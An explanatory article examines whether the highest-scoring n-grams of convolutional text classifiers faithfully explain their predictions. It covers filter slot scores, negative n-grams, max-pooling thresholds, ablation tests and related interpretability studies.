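# Do the highest-scoring n-grams of a convolutional text classifier drive its predictions? Mechanisms and faithfulness tests

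## How a convolutional text classifier works and what its n-gram explanations claim

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into fixed categories, such as positive and negative product reviews. A convolutional text classifier does this with a small neural network that scores every n-gram in the text, meaning every run of n consecutive words (here usually two to four). The network keeps only the highest scores and computes the category from them. Each of these scores belongs to a phrase in the text, so people often explain the network's output by showing the phrases that scored highest. Someone who sees "did n't work" highlighted in a negative review will take that phrase to be the reason for the classification. It may be, but a high score is an intermediate result, and its effect on the classification depends on the rest of the network.

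Convolution came to text from image recognition, where it lets a network recognise an object anywhere in a picture. The usual design for text goes back to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), which put a single convolutional layer on top of pretrained word vectors and beat the best earlier results on four of seven benchmarks. All four concerned sentiment or opinion, where a short phrase is often enough to determine the label.

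Goldberg (2015), in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*, illustrates the appeal of convolutional networks with the sentence "it was not good, it was actually quite bad". Swapping "good" and "bad" reverses the meaning, but a model that only averages word vectors gets the same input either way. Giving every pair of words its own vector would fix that, but the vectors for "quite good" and "very good" would then be unrelated, so a model trained on only one of them would learn nothing about the other. A convolutional network computes the score of a phrase from the vectors of its words, so similar phrases get similar scores.

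Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have since become the usual choice. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), for example, compares fine-tuned transformer encoders and prompted large language models for production use. Convolutional classifiers remain in use for narrower jobs. In *Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless Architecture*, Kandappareddigari, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) use one to assign customs codes to product descriptions at Schneider Electric, and give cost and explainability among their reasons. *Towards Intelligent Legal Document Analysis* (2026) covers their use in sorting case law. In *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding*, Toh, Kongkamol and colleagues (2026) found a convolutional classifier at or near the top of five architectures for spotting cancer cases in a Thai hospital's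 pathology reports, though they tested no pretrained transformers. Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, use one to screen the reasoning traces on which they train a large language model.

### One review through the network

In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network with ten filters on reviews of electronic products and printed the network's scores for a review it classified as negative. The unpunctuated review starts "this product sucked was not loud at all", continues "lights did n't work overall a bad product" and ends with a complaint about how much space the product takes up.

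The network first replaces each word with a vector, a list of d numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts start out with similar vectors, which is not always what a classifier needs. In the vectors Kim started with, which came from a model trained on 100 billion words of news, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", but after further training on movie reviews it was "terrible".

Next, a window slides over the text one word at a time. At each position i, the network joins the vectors of the words in the window end to end into one vector, u_i, for the n-gram that starts there. Jacovi and colleagues used 50 numbers per word, so a three-word n-gram becomes a list of 150. The review has 22 words, counting "did" and "n't" separately, so it has 20 three-word n-grams, plus a few at the edges that include padding (blank filler words, written PAD).

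A filter is a learned pattern of weights, f_j, with the same length as u_i. Its score for an n-gram is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

F_ij = u_i · f_j

Here i indexes the n-grams and j indexes the filters. Because u_i is a concatenation of word vectors, the score is a sum of one part per word. In the example network, filter 4 assigns 1.21, 0.97 and 2.65 to the three words of "did n't work", for a total score of 4.83.

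Max-pooling then keeps, for each filter, only its highest score in the text, and rectification (ReLU) sets that score to zero if it is negative:

p_j = ReLU(max_i F_ij)

The result p_j is the pooled value of filter j, and the n-gram that supplied it is a selected n-gram. Kim adds a constant to each filter's scores and rectifies before pooling. The order makes no difference, because rectification never puts a lower score above a higher one. For the example review, adding up the word scores that Jacovi and colleagues print gives these pooled values:

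| Filter | Class it supports | Selected n-gram | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | product sucked was | 2.27 |
| 1 | positive | overall a bad | 2.77 |
| 2 | negative | lights did n't | 2.42 |
| 3 | negative | PAD this product | 1.74 |
| 4 | negative | did n't work | 4.83 |
| 5 | negative | sucked was not | 2.89 |
| 6 | positive | work overall a | 3.59 |
| 7 | negative | was not loud | 3.04 |
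| 8 | negative | a bad product | 3.95 |
| 9 | positive | PAD PAD this | 2.19 |

These ten numbers are all that the last layer receives. The words are gone by then, and so are their positions and the number of times a phrase occurred: a review that repeated "did n't work" five times would give filter 4 the same pooled value as a review with the phrase once. The last layer computes

o = softmax(Wp)

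where p is the list of all pooled values and W is a table of output weights with one row per class and one column per filter. The product Wp contains one score per class. Softmax turns these class scores into probabilities, the entries of o, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

With only two classes the formula gets simpler. Let v_j be filter j's weight for the positive class minus its weight for the negative class. The positive class score then exceeds the negative one by

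z = v_1 p_1 + v_2 p_2 + … + v_m p_m

for a network with m filters, apart from a constant that some versions add. The probability of the positive class is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so the network classifies the text as positive when z is above zero. Each term v_j p_j is the contribution of one filter.

Jacovi and colleagues do not report this network's output weights, so the two used here are invented for illustration. If v_4 were −0.6, "did n't work" would contribute 4.83 × −0.6, or about −2.9, to z. If v_6 were 0.5, "work overall a" would contribute about +1.8. With only these two filters, z would be −1.1 and the probability of a positive review would be about 25%.

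Training adjusts the word vectors, filters and output weights together until the probabilities fit the labelled examples. Nothing in this procedure requires a filter to respond to only one kind of phrase. Goldberg writes that each filter will "ideally" specialise in a particular sort of clue, and explanations based on n-grams rely heavily on the assumption that this happens.

### Three explanations drawn from the same scores

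One common explanation lists the n-grams that score highest for a single filter across a large collection of texts. For one filter in a network that Jacovi and colleagues trained on electronics reviews, the list begins with "still working perfect", "works - perfect" and "isolation proves invaluable". Such a list implies that the filter responds to phrases of this kind, but it contains no information about any particular review. People still use it to explain single predictions. When the filter has a high value for a review, they infer that the review contains something like "still working perfect", but that inference needs separate evidence.

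Another kind of explanation lists the n-grams the network selected from one text. Anyone with access to the network can trace each pooled value back to the n-gram that supplied it, which gives the ten phrases in the table for the example review. The claim is that the network computed its output from only these n-grams, which is true by construction for a one-layer network. Editing the rest of the text doesn't change the output unless the edit creates an n-gram that outscores one of the selected n-grams.

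The claim is also weak. The table includes "PAD PAD this", which is not a plausible reason for a prediction, and the list does not show which phrases affected the prediction or which class they favored. The claim is even weaker for larger networks. Kim used 300 filters, 100 each for windows of three, four and five words, and the sentences in his movie-review data averaged 20 words. A 20-word sentence has only 51 n-grams of those lengths, so the n-grams selected by 300 filters can easily cover the whole sentence.

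Jacovi and colleagues therefore proposed showing only the selected n-grams whose scores pass a threshold set separately for each filter. In the example review, three phrases remain: "did n't work", "sucked was not" and "a bad product". "Was not loud" is dropped with a score of 3.04, while "sucked was not" is kept with 2.89, because their filters have different thresholds. This display makes a much stronger claim because it implies that the other seven phrases were irrelevant to the decision, even though the classifier used their scores to make it. Of the three displays, this one looks most like an explanation a person would give.

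### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. To show the harm in confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

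The three phrases left over from the example review are plausible, since most people asked to justify the label "negative" would underline much the same words. That agreement is evidence about reviews and how people read them. It doesn't show that the network used these phrases, because they would look equally convincing if it had based its output on something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not think faithfulness can be checked by seeing whether an explanation helps its users. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the content-word highlights more, so they accept correct answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They object for a similar reason to scoring highlights against words that human annotators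 have marked. A model sometimes makes mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake ought to look odd.

They also warn against assuming a model is interpretable because its design seems transparent. This mistake is easy to make with a one-layer convolutional network, because its formulas fit on three lines and every pooled value corresponds to a phrase. The formulas determine which n-grams the network selected, but highlighting a phrase doesn't show its output weight or the n-grams it narrowly outscored, both of which affect how much the phrase mattered.

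Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and a thorough enough search will find an input where it is wrong. Their approach seems right for n-gram explanations, since the same display may work well for one review and badly for another.

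### What "drives the prediction" can mean

It is hard to test whether an n-gram drives a prediction without first defining "drives". The word has at least three possible meanings here, and an n-gram can satisfy one but fail another.

On the weakest reading, the score correlates with the output. Jacovi and colleagues use this reading to set their thresholds. They assign each filter the class for which it has the largest output weight, run the network over many texts, and check how often the network predicts that class when the filter's pooled value is high. They explain that they used correlation because they could not directly measure which values influence the final decision. But correlation can arise without influence. A filter whose output weights are nearly the same for both classes hardly affects the result, yet its values may track the prediction closely if it responds to the same phrases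 as a filter that has more influence.

A stricter reading uses the contribution, v_j p_j, which is the amount the pooled value adds to the class score. It is exact for a single text and can be positive or negative. "Work overall a" has the third-highest score of the ten selected n-grams, well ahead of "sucked was not", but its filter supports the positive class. Ranking the phrases by score would therefore present it as a leading reason for a negative classification, even though it counted against that classification. Contributions are this easy to calculate only when a single linear layer follows the pooling. With non-linear layers between the pooling and the output, a filter no longer has one fixed weight per class, and Jacovi and colleagues say its contribution is significantly harder to determine.

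Most readers probably take a highlighted phrase in a third sense, to mean that the output would have been different without it. Jacovi and Goldberg treat highlights as claims about which parts of the input matter most, and describe erasure as a way to test them. Deleting the supposedly important words should change the output, and deleting the supposedly unimportant ones should leave it the same. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two standard measures built on this idea. The deletion effect of an n-gram is the change in the output when that n-gram is deleted.

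The effect of deleting an n-gram can differ from its contribution. After a selected n-gram is deleted, its filter passes on the highest score among the remaining n-grams, which may be nearly as high. Neighbouring n-grams also share words. Deleting "did n't work" from the example review also destroys "lights did n't", which a negative filter had selected, and "work overall a", which a positive filter had selected. The resulting changes to the output partly cancel. Erasure tests usually assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. Overlapping n-grams violate it even in a network this simple.

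## What a filter's list of top-scoring n-grams leaves out

The list of top-scoring n-grams for one electronics-review filter begins with "still working perfect" and "works - perfect", so the filter seems to detect praise for products that keep working. The list gives one score per phrase, and splitting that score by word shows a good deal that the list omits.

### One score per word position

An n-gram's score is a sum of one part per word, because the filter has a separate block of weights for each position in the window. Jacovi and colleagues call these blocks slots. For a three-word filter:

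F = w_1 · f(1) + w_2 · f(2) + w_3 · f(3)

Here w_k is the vector of the k-th word and f(k) is the k-th slot. The three terms, kept apart instead of added up, are the n-gram's slot activation vector. One filter trained on electronics reviews gives these values:

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is only useful | 2.30 | −2.82 | 3.96 | 3.44 |
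| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
| is extremely limited | 2.30 | 3.24 | −2.80 | 2.74 |

Replacing "extremely" with "not" lowers the phrase's score by 6.64 points, but "useful" adds 3.96 in both phrases. A slot score depends only on the word and its position, so the filter cannot represent that "not" reverses the meaning of "useful". It subtracts 3.4 from every phrase with "not" in the middle, including "is not terrible".

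Jacovi and colleagues trained their networks on three collections of reviews: about 10,000 short movie reviews, 200,000 reviews of electronic products (plus 25,000 for testing) and 560,000 business reviews from Yelp (plus 38,000 for testing). The networks had 10 or 50 filters, far fewer than Kim's 300, with windows of two, three and four words. The smaller number of filters matters for one of the findings below.

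### Phrases that nobody writes

Each slot contributes to a filter's score independently, so picking the best word for each slot gives the highest score that any combination of words could reach. In one filter, "still working perfect" scores 1.58 + 1.22 + 3.62 = 6.42, while the best words for the three slots are "saves" (2.52), "delight" (2.29) and "invaluable" (4.19), for a total of 9.0. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish natural n-grams, which occur in a large corpus, from possible n-grams, which include any string of words, such as "saves delight invaluable". Averaged over the filters of their electronics network, the best natural n-gram scored 30% below the best possible one.

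The top natural n-grams almost never score high in every slot. "Absolutely gorgeous ." is the top n-gram for another filter, and "gorgeous" contributes 3.84 of its 5.36 points. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether the filter responds to the whole phrase or mainly to one word.

Listing the top-scoring words for each slot doesn't solve the problem, because most of them do not appear in any high-scoring natural n-gram. In the third slot of the "still working perfect" filter, "cm" scores 3.61 and "perfect" 3.62, while "england" scores 3.09 and "great" only 2.65. Jacovi and colleagues explain this with the word "crt" (an old type of screen), which scores 2.1 in the first slot. N-grams that start with "crt" rarely have high-scoring words in the other slots, so max-pooling rarely selects them, and an inaccurate score for "crt" has little effect on the output. They call such scores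 "essentially random".

The same gap may make the network easy to mislead. A pooled value has no upper limit and its output weight is fixed, so a filter's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its score. For the filter whose top natural n-gram is "poorly designed junk" (7.31), the string "poorly displaying landfill" scores 10.28. Adding that string to a review would make the filter's contribution about 40% larger than any phrase in the corpus could. Jacovi and colleagues suggested that a few such strings might flip a classification, but left the attack for future work.

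In much larger networks too, even the highest-scoring text in a huge corpus may not be close to a unit's maximum activation. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe individual neurons (single computing units) of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using these descriptions, a model could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

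### Several patterns in one filter

Jacovi and colleagues considered two explanations for why natural n-grams score highly in only some of a filter's slots. One is that a filter detects several kinds of phrase, each of which relies on different slots.

To test this, they took the n-grams whose scores passed a filter's threshold and used mean-shift clustering to group them by their slot activation vectors. Mean-shift treats each vector as a point and repeatedly moves it to the average of nearby points until it settles where the points are densest. Points that settle in the same place form a cluster, and nobody has to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

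One filter from the Yelp network split into two clusters, containing 83% and 17% of its n-grams. Ranked by the sum of their slot scores, the strongest of the phrases that Jacovi and colleagues print are:

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Score | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | 83% |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | 83% |
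| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 | 83% |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | 17% |
| go wrong pairing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 | 9.74 | 17% |

The first three n-grams alone would suggest that the filter detects emphatic praise. The fourth scores only 0.02 points lower and has nothing to do with emphasis, so a list that stopped at three would leave out this second pattern.

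This filter counts "go wrong" toward the positive class because the words nearly always follow "can't" or "won't" on Yelp, as in "you can't go wrong pairing this with a salad". The three-word window that starts at "go" doesn't include the negation, and the filter could learn the positive association without it. A complaint about what can "go wrong when" the kitchen is busy therefore gets the same score for that phrase as praise would.

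The two patterns are unrelated as phrases, but they have the same effect on the output. With a single linear layer after pooling, a filter has one output weight per class, so everything it detects pushes that class's score in the same direction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes a related point about language models. One neuron in the study adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A filter whose top phrases seem unrelated may likewise have a simple effect on the output.

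Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg write that filters often have several patterns, but they illustrate this with one filter and give no count. The number of patterns found also depends on the radius chosen for mean-shift clustering, since a narrower radius produces more clusters. In the notes published with their code, they warn that "clustering is not an exact science". The small number of filters may also have contributed to the multiple patterns, since each filter in a network of 50 has to cover more kinds of phrase than each filter in a network of 300.

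Researchers disagree about whether individual neurons in large networks have one main role or several. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for neurons with several unrelated roles, including an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in their language model had one dominant role, though some did not. These results make it reasonable to expect one main pattern per unit in such models, but we can't use them, or a list of a filter's top ten n-grams, to identify which filters in a particular text classifier are exceptions.

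### Words that count against a phrase

The second explanation for the half-filled slots is that some of them rule words out. In the Yelp filter, the first slot of the "was super intriguing" pattern usually contains a filler word or punctuation mark and adds little to the score. But n-grams with "not" or "n't" in that position do not pass the threshold, so the slot seems to matter mainly for excluding such n-grams.

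A list of top n-grams can't show this, because the phrases with the highest scores don't contain the words that lower a score. Jacovi and colleagues therefore search for what they call negative n-grams. For each top-scoring phrase in each cluster, they look through the n-grams below the threshold for those that differ from it in the fewest words (the smallest Hamming distance). For "is extremely useful", the search finds the other three phrases in the first table above, each of which differs by one word.

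These near misses fail for different reasons. "Is extremely limited" lacks "useful", the word that supplied the largest share of the score, while "is not useful" contains it but also contains "not", which cancels it. Jacovi and colleagues separate the two cases by leaving out the most negative slot score and checking whether the rest would pass the threshold. They do not report this filter's threshold, but if it were 6, "is not useful" would pass with 6.26 without the −3.4 for "not", so "not" alone keeps it below the threshold. "Is extremely limited" would still fail without its −2.8, because it would reach only 5.54.

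Their examples also show that the second slot gives low scores to words other than negations. "Only" scores −2.82 there, well below "no" at −1.88, and "probably" scores −1.66. These words all tend to precede weaker praise, so "positive unless negated" would be too simple a description of this filter.

This kind of suppression works only within a single n-gram. In "not all that useful", the n-gram that ends in "useful" is "all that useful", so "not" has no effect on its score. A low score for one phrase also doesn't prevent the filter from passing on a higher score from elsewhere in the review. And the score of "is not useful" is still above zero. If the filter supports the positive class, as its phrases suggest, "is not useful" can give that class less support than "is extremely useful" would, but it can't make the filter's output evidence for the negative class.

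In image networks, too, a unit's top examples leave out what suppresses it, and researchers have measured this suppression. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the last layer of VGG19, an image classifier, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, 0.94 with a patch from the images that activated the unit least, and 3.88 with a patch from the images that activated it most. A collection of top examples therefore would not have revealed the suppression. The suppressing patches often came from similar classes. For example, a unit important for recognising Border collies responded negatively to features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog.

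Hesse and colleagues recommend looking at the lowest-scoring examples as well as the highest. The code from Jacovi and colleagues prints the lowest-scoring n-grams for each filter but does not include the search for negative n-grams. For text, that search seems more informative than a list of the lowest scores. The lowest-scoring n-gram usually scores badly in every slot and may have no connection to anything the filter detects. A negative n-gram such as "is not useful" differs from a top-scoring phrase by only one word, so it identifies the word that lowers the score.

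### The middle of the range

Max-pooling takes a value from every filter for every review, but most reviews contain nothing like "still working perfect", so many of these values are well below the scores on the list. In the Yelp filter, the centre of the larger cluster has slot scores of 0.75, 1.97 and 2.79, for a total of 5.51. A typical phrase from that cluster therefore scores little more than half as much as "was super intriguing", even though the threshold has already removed the weakest n-grams.

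Mid-range activations can also come from different kinds of input than the strongest ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in language models, too, different subjects tend to occupy different parts of a neuron's activation range.

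Weaker scores may also matter for the output. Oikarinen and Weng switched off a neuron, measured how much accuracy and loss changed on each image, and added up these changes. The 15 images with the highest activations accounted for 0.258% of the total on average. This is more than their 0.03% share of the images, but nearly all of the change came from other images. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%.

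Tigges and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, neurons had most of their influence when their activation was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In the blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The share of neurons that had to be kept per token varied a lot between models. It was 37.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% for the largest.

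Even under the more favourable result, a short list would omit nearly all of a filter's strong cases. In a corpus with a million n-grams, the top 3% of a filter's scores belong to 30,000 of them, so someone who reads the first ten has seen one in 3,000 of the strong cases. Middling scores are also harder to dismiss in text classifiers than in these language models, because each filter in a classifier passes on a single value for the whole text, and that value is often middling.

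### Another corpus, another list

A list of top n-grams depends on the corpus as well as the filter, so a list from one corpus can mislead. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, an early transformer language model, and looked up the sentences with the highest values for individual neurons in its last layer. Among Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements that began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have described the neuron clearly and confidently, but would have missed the other patterns.

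Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held a neuron's top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets and 14% of the random sets.

The more damaging result came from a control in which Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences along random directions. These are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons, which nobody would expect to stand for anything. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the resulting sets of sentences. The researchers favour the explanation that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be alike. The patterns change from one source to the next because the sources occupy different regions of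 BERT's space. Some patterns were probably imaginary, since one annotator found 0.56 per set and another found 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test convolutional classifiers, where the problem is simpler in one respect. A filter gives an n-gram the same score in every corpus, so a new corpus changes only which n-grams can appear on the list. But a convolutional network also gives similar scores to similar phrases, and would do so even with random filter weights. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that training shaped the filter to detect that kind of phrase. Listing the top n-grams for a few random filters, with the same word vectors, would take little compute and would show how much coherence arises without training the filters.

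*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a specific next word, using examples from the Pile, a collection of many different text sources. It gives this variety as one reason its results may escape the illusion, but concedes that all of a neuron's top examples might still come from one part of the collection. Results from Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this would happen often. When they compared two sources for the same neuron, the ranges of the ten highest values overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, a merged top-ten list would contain sentences from only one source and omit the pattern found in the other. Listing the top examples separately for each source avoids this problem and is closer to what Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

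Even within one corpus, the choice of examples can change which features of a model seem easiest to interpret. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied features that a second network extracts from a language model. One model described each feature from examples that activated it, and another scored the description. The researchers then drew new examples from the same corpus. On three of their four measures, the old and new lists of the ten features that seemed easiest to interpret overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. The descriptions stayed similar in wording, so rereading them would not have revealed that the ranking had changed.

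## What max-pooling selects by default, and the threshold experiment

Max-pooling always keeps a filter's highest score, so a filter that responds to complaints selects an n-gram even from a review that contains no complaints. The filter's output is zero only if every n-gram scores below zero. That did not happen for any filter in the two reviews that Jacovi and colleagues print for their ten-filter network.

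One of the two is the negative review from the first section. The other is positive. It begins "my UNK fits perfectly" (UNK replaces a rare word) and goes on to praise the product's looks and the protection it offers. Adding up the printed word scores gives these pooled values:

| Filter | Class it supports | Selected from the positive review | Pooled value | Pooled value in the negative review |
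|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | PAD PAD my | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1 | positive | . very well | 5.78 | 2.77 |
| 2 | negative | PAD my UNK | 1.45 | 2.42 |
| 3 | negative | UNK fits perfectly | 0.92 | 1.74 |
| 4 | negative | looking and offers | 1.22 | 4.83 |
| 5 | negative | good protection PAD | 2.11 | 2.89 |
| 6 | positive | UNK fits perfectly | 4.12 | 3.59 |
| 7 | negative | fits perfectly . | 2.10 | 3.04 |
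| 8 | negative | . very well | 1.41 | 3.95 |
| 9 | positive | perfectly . very | 4.57 | 2.19 |

The best match for filter 4, which selected "did n't work" from the negative review, is now "looking and offers". Filter 5, which also supports the negative class, selects "good protection". Someone who saw all ten n-grams, each marked with its filter's class, would conclude that "good protection" pushed the prediction toward the negative class.

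Adding a sentence to a review can raise a filter's pooled value but almost never lowers it, because the filter has more n-grams to score. A middling score in a long review is therefore weaker evidence that the review contains the kind of phrase the filter responds to than the same score in a short review.

### Deliberate and accidental n-grams

Jacovi and colleagues call a selected n-gram deliberate if its filter gave it a high score, and accidental if its score was low but nothing else in the text scored higher. They expect only deliberate n-grams to be informative about the classification.

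The same phrase can match one filter strongly and be selected by default for another. In the positive review, ". very well" scores 5.78 on filter 1, which supports the positive class, and 1.41 on filter 8, which supports the negative class. It makes sense to show the phrase as a reason for the positive prediction, but max-pooling seems to have selected it for filter 8 only because no phrase in the review matched that filter well.

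Applying the distinction requires a boundary between high and low scores, which the network's formulas don't contain. Jacovi and colleagues assume that each filter has a threshold below which its values can be ignored. They estimate each threshold from the network's behavior on many texts, then test the assumption by removing all values below it.

### Setting a threshold for each filter

The procedure starts by giving each filter a class identity, which is the class for which it has the largest output weight:

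c_j = argmax_k W_kj

Here k runs over the classes. With two classes, the class identity depends only on the sign of v_j, the difference between the filter's two output weights. A filter with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 has the same class identity as one with weights of 2 and −2.

Next, Jacovi and colleagues run the network over a collection of texts. For each text, they record the filter's pooled value and whether the network predicted the filter's class. They use the network's prediction rather than the correct label because they want to explain what the network does, including its mistakes.

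They then calculate the purity of each possible threshold t, which is the share of the values at or above t that came with a matching prediction:

purity(j, t) = (texts with p_j ≥ t and prediction c_j) / (texts with p_j ≥ t)

The filter's threshold is the lowest t with a high enough purity. Jacovi and colleagues settled on 0.75 because it worked well in their experiments. An invented example with eight reviews and a filter that supports the negative class shows how this works:

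| Pooled value | Network's prediction | Purity if the threshold is set here |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | negative | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 4.1 | negative | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 3.6 | negative | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 3.2 | positive | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 2.9 | negative | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2.4 | positive | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 2.1 | positive | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 1.4 | negative | 5/8 = 0.63 |

The threshold is 2.9, the lowest value with a purity of at least 0.75. The three values below it count as accidental, even the 1.4 from a review that the network classified as negative. The 3.2 counts as deliberate, although the network classified that review as positive.

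A purity of 0.75 is a fairly mild requirement, because a threshold of zero already gives a purity of about 0.5 if a network predicts each of two classes half the time.

### Zeroing everything below the threshold

To test the assumption, Jacovi and colleagues replaced rectification with a function that sets values below each filter's threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This is a form of filter ablation, since it zeroes pooled values inside the network rather than altering the text. It applies to all filters at once, but switches each one off only in the texts where it scores low. If the low values play no part in the classification, accuracy should not fall.

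In the main test, on short movie reviews, thresholds set for a purity of 0.75 removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Electronics reviews gave similar results. The share of values removed rose roughly linearly with the required purity.

The thresholds' effects varied widely between filters. For one filter in the movie-review network, the threshold removed 99.99% of the values, which would leave about one value across 10,000 reviews. The network was no less accurate with this filter effectively switched off.

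The experiment shows that these networks could classify reviews about as accurately without nearly half of their pooled values, which is a good reason not to present every selected n-gram as a cause of the prediction. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) finds n-gram detectors in much larger models and calls the same finding "almost trivial" for small text classifiers. But the design of a convolutional network doesn't determine how many of the selected n-grams it can do without, so that had to be measured.

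Jacovi and colleagues infer that because the network can drop 44% of the pooled values, it can also drop 44% of the selected n-grams. The two shares can differ, because several filters may select the same n-gram. In the positive review, for example, the ten pooled values come from eight n-grams. Two filters selected "UNK fits perfectly", so it is removed from the explanation only if it falls below both filters' thresholds.

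### Why a removed value may still have mattered

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the network ignores values below the threshold, but add that the threshold is "presumably soft". *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on the workshop where they presented the work, omits this qualification and describes low activations as having no effect on the prediction. That can't be literally true of the original network, because its last layer multiplies every pooled value by the filter's output weight, whether the value is 1.22 or 4.83. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze make this objection in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020), arguing that accidental n-grams still influence the decision.

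The rise in accuracy supports their objection, because accuracy can't change unless some predictions change. Many more predictions may have changed than the net gain accounts for. If the thresholds corrected 60 predictions out of 1,000 and made 55 others wrong, accuracy would rise by only half a percentage point, even though 115 reviews switched class. Counting unchanged predictions would be a more direct test than measuring accuracy.

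Removing accidental n-grams is most likely to switch a prediction when the case is close. Suppose that the deliberate n-grams in a review contribute +2.4 and −2.2 to z, the positive class's score minus the negative class's, and that several accidental n-grams together contribute −0.5. Then z is −0.3, which gives the positive class a 43% probability, and the network classifies the review as negative. Without the accidental n-grams, z is +0.2 and the probability is 55%. The remaining highlights would then explain a positive prediction, although the original network's prediction was negative.

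The basis for a prediction can change even when the prediction stays the same. Accidental values occur in filters for both classes, so the effects of removing them partly cancel. And if a filter's pooled value never falls below about 1, even for glowing reviews, that minimum works like a constant added to one class score. Training sets the other weights with this constant in place. Replacing a low value with zero removes both the constant and any information the value carried, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. Replacing it with the filter's average low value would remove the information but keep the constant.

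The experiment also needs a control that removes values at random, and Jacovi and colleagues describe none. A network may tolerate heavy losses for reasons unrelated to thresholds. Its filters may overlap, so that one makes up for another. Many networks are also trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero at each step. For example, Del Gaizo, Sherard and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of coronary artery bypass graft outcomes using a single surgical note*, dropped half of the values before the last layer of their convolutional classifier. A network trained this way should cope fairly well without 44% of its values, whichever ones they are. A fair control would remove random values with about the same total size as those the thresholds removed, since losing low values does the least damage. If the control did as little damage, the thresholds would not have identified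 anything special.

The thresholds are based on correlation, so a filter's purity depends on the other filters as much as on the filter itself. If a filter pushes strongly toward the negative class in a review but the other filters outweigh it, the review counts as a mismatch and lowers the filter's purity, even though the filter had a large effect on z. The filter's exact contribution, v_j p_j, would reflect that effect.

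### Checking one prediction at a time

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze avoid the problem with averages by testing individual predictions. They switch off an n-gram by zeroing the pooled values of all the filters that selected it. The n-gram is necessary if this changes the predicted class. A set of n-grams is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same when all the other n-grams that favor that class are switched off.

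In the sufficiency test, the n-grams that count against the predicted class stay active. Otherwise the test would be too easy to pass, because a single weak phrase in favor of a class can determine the prediction when no n-grams count against that class.

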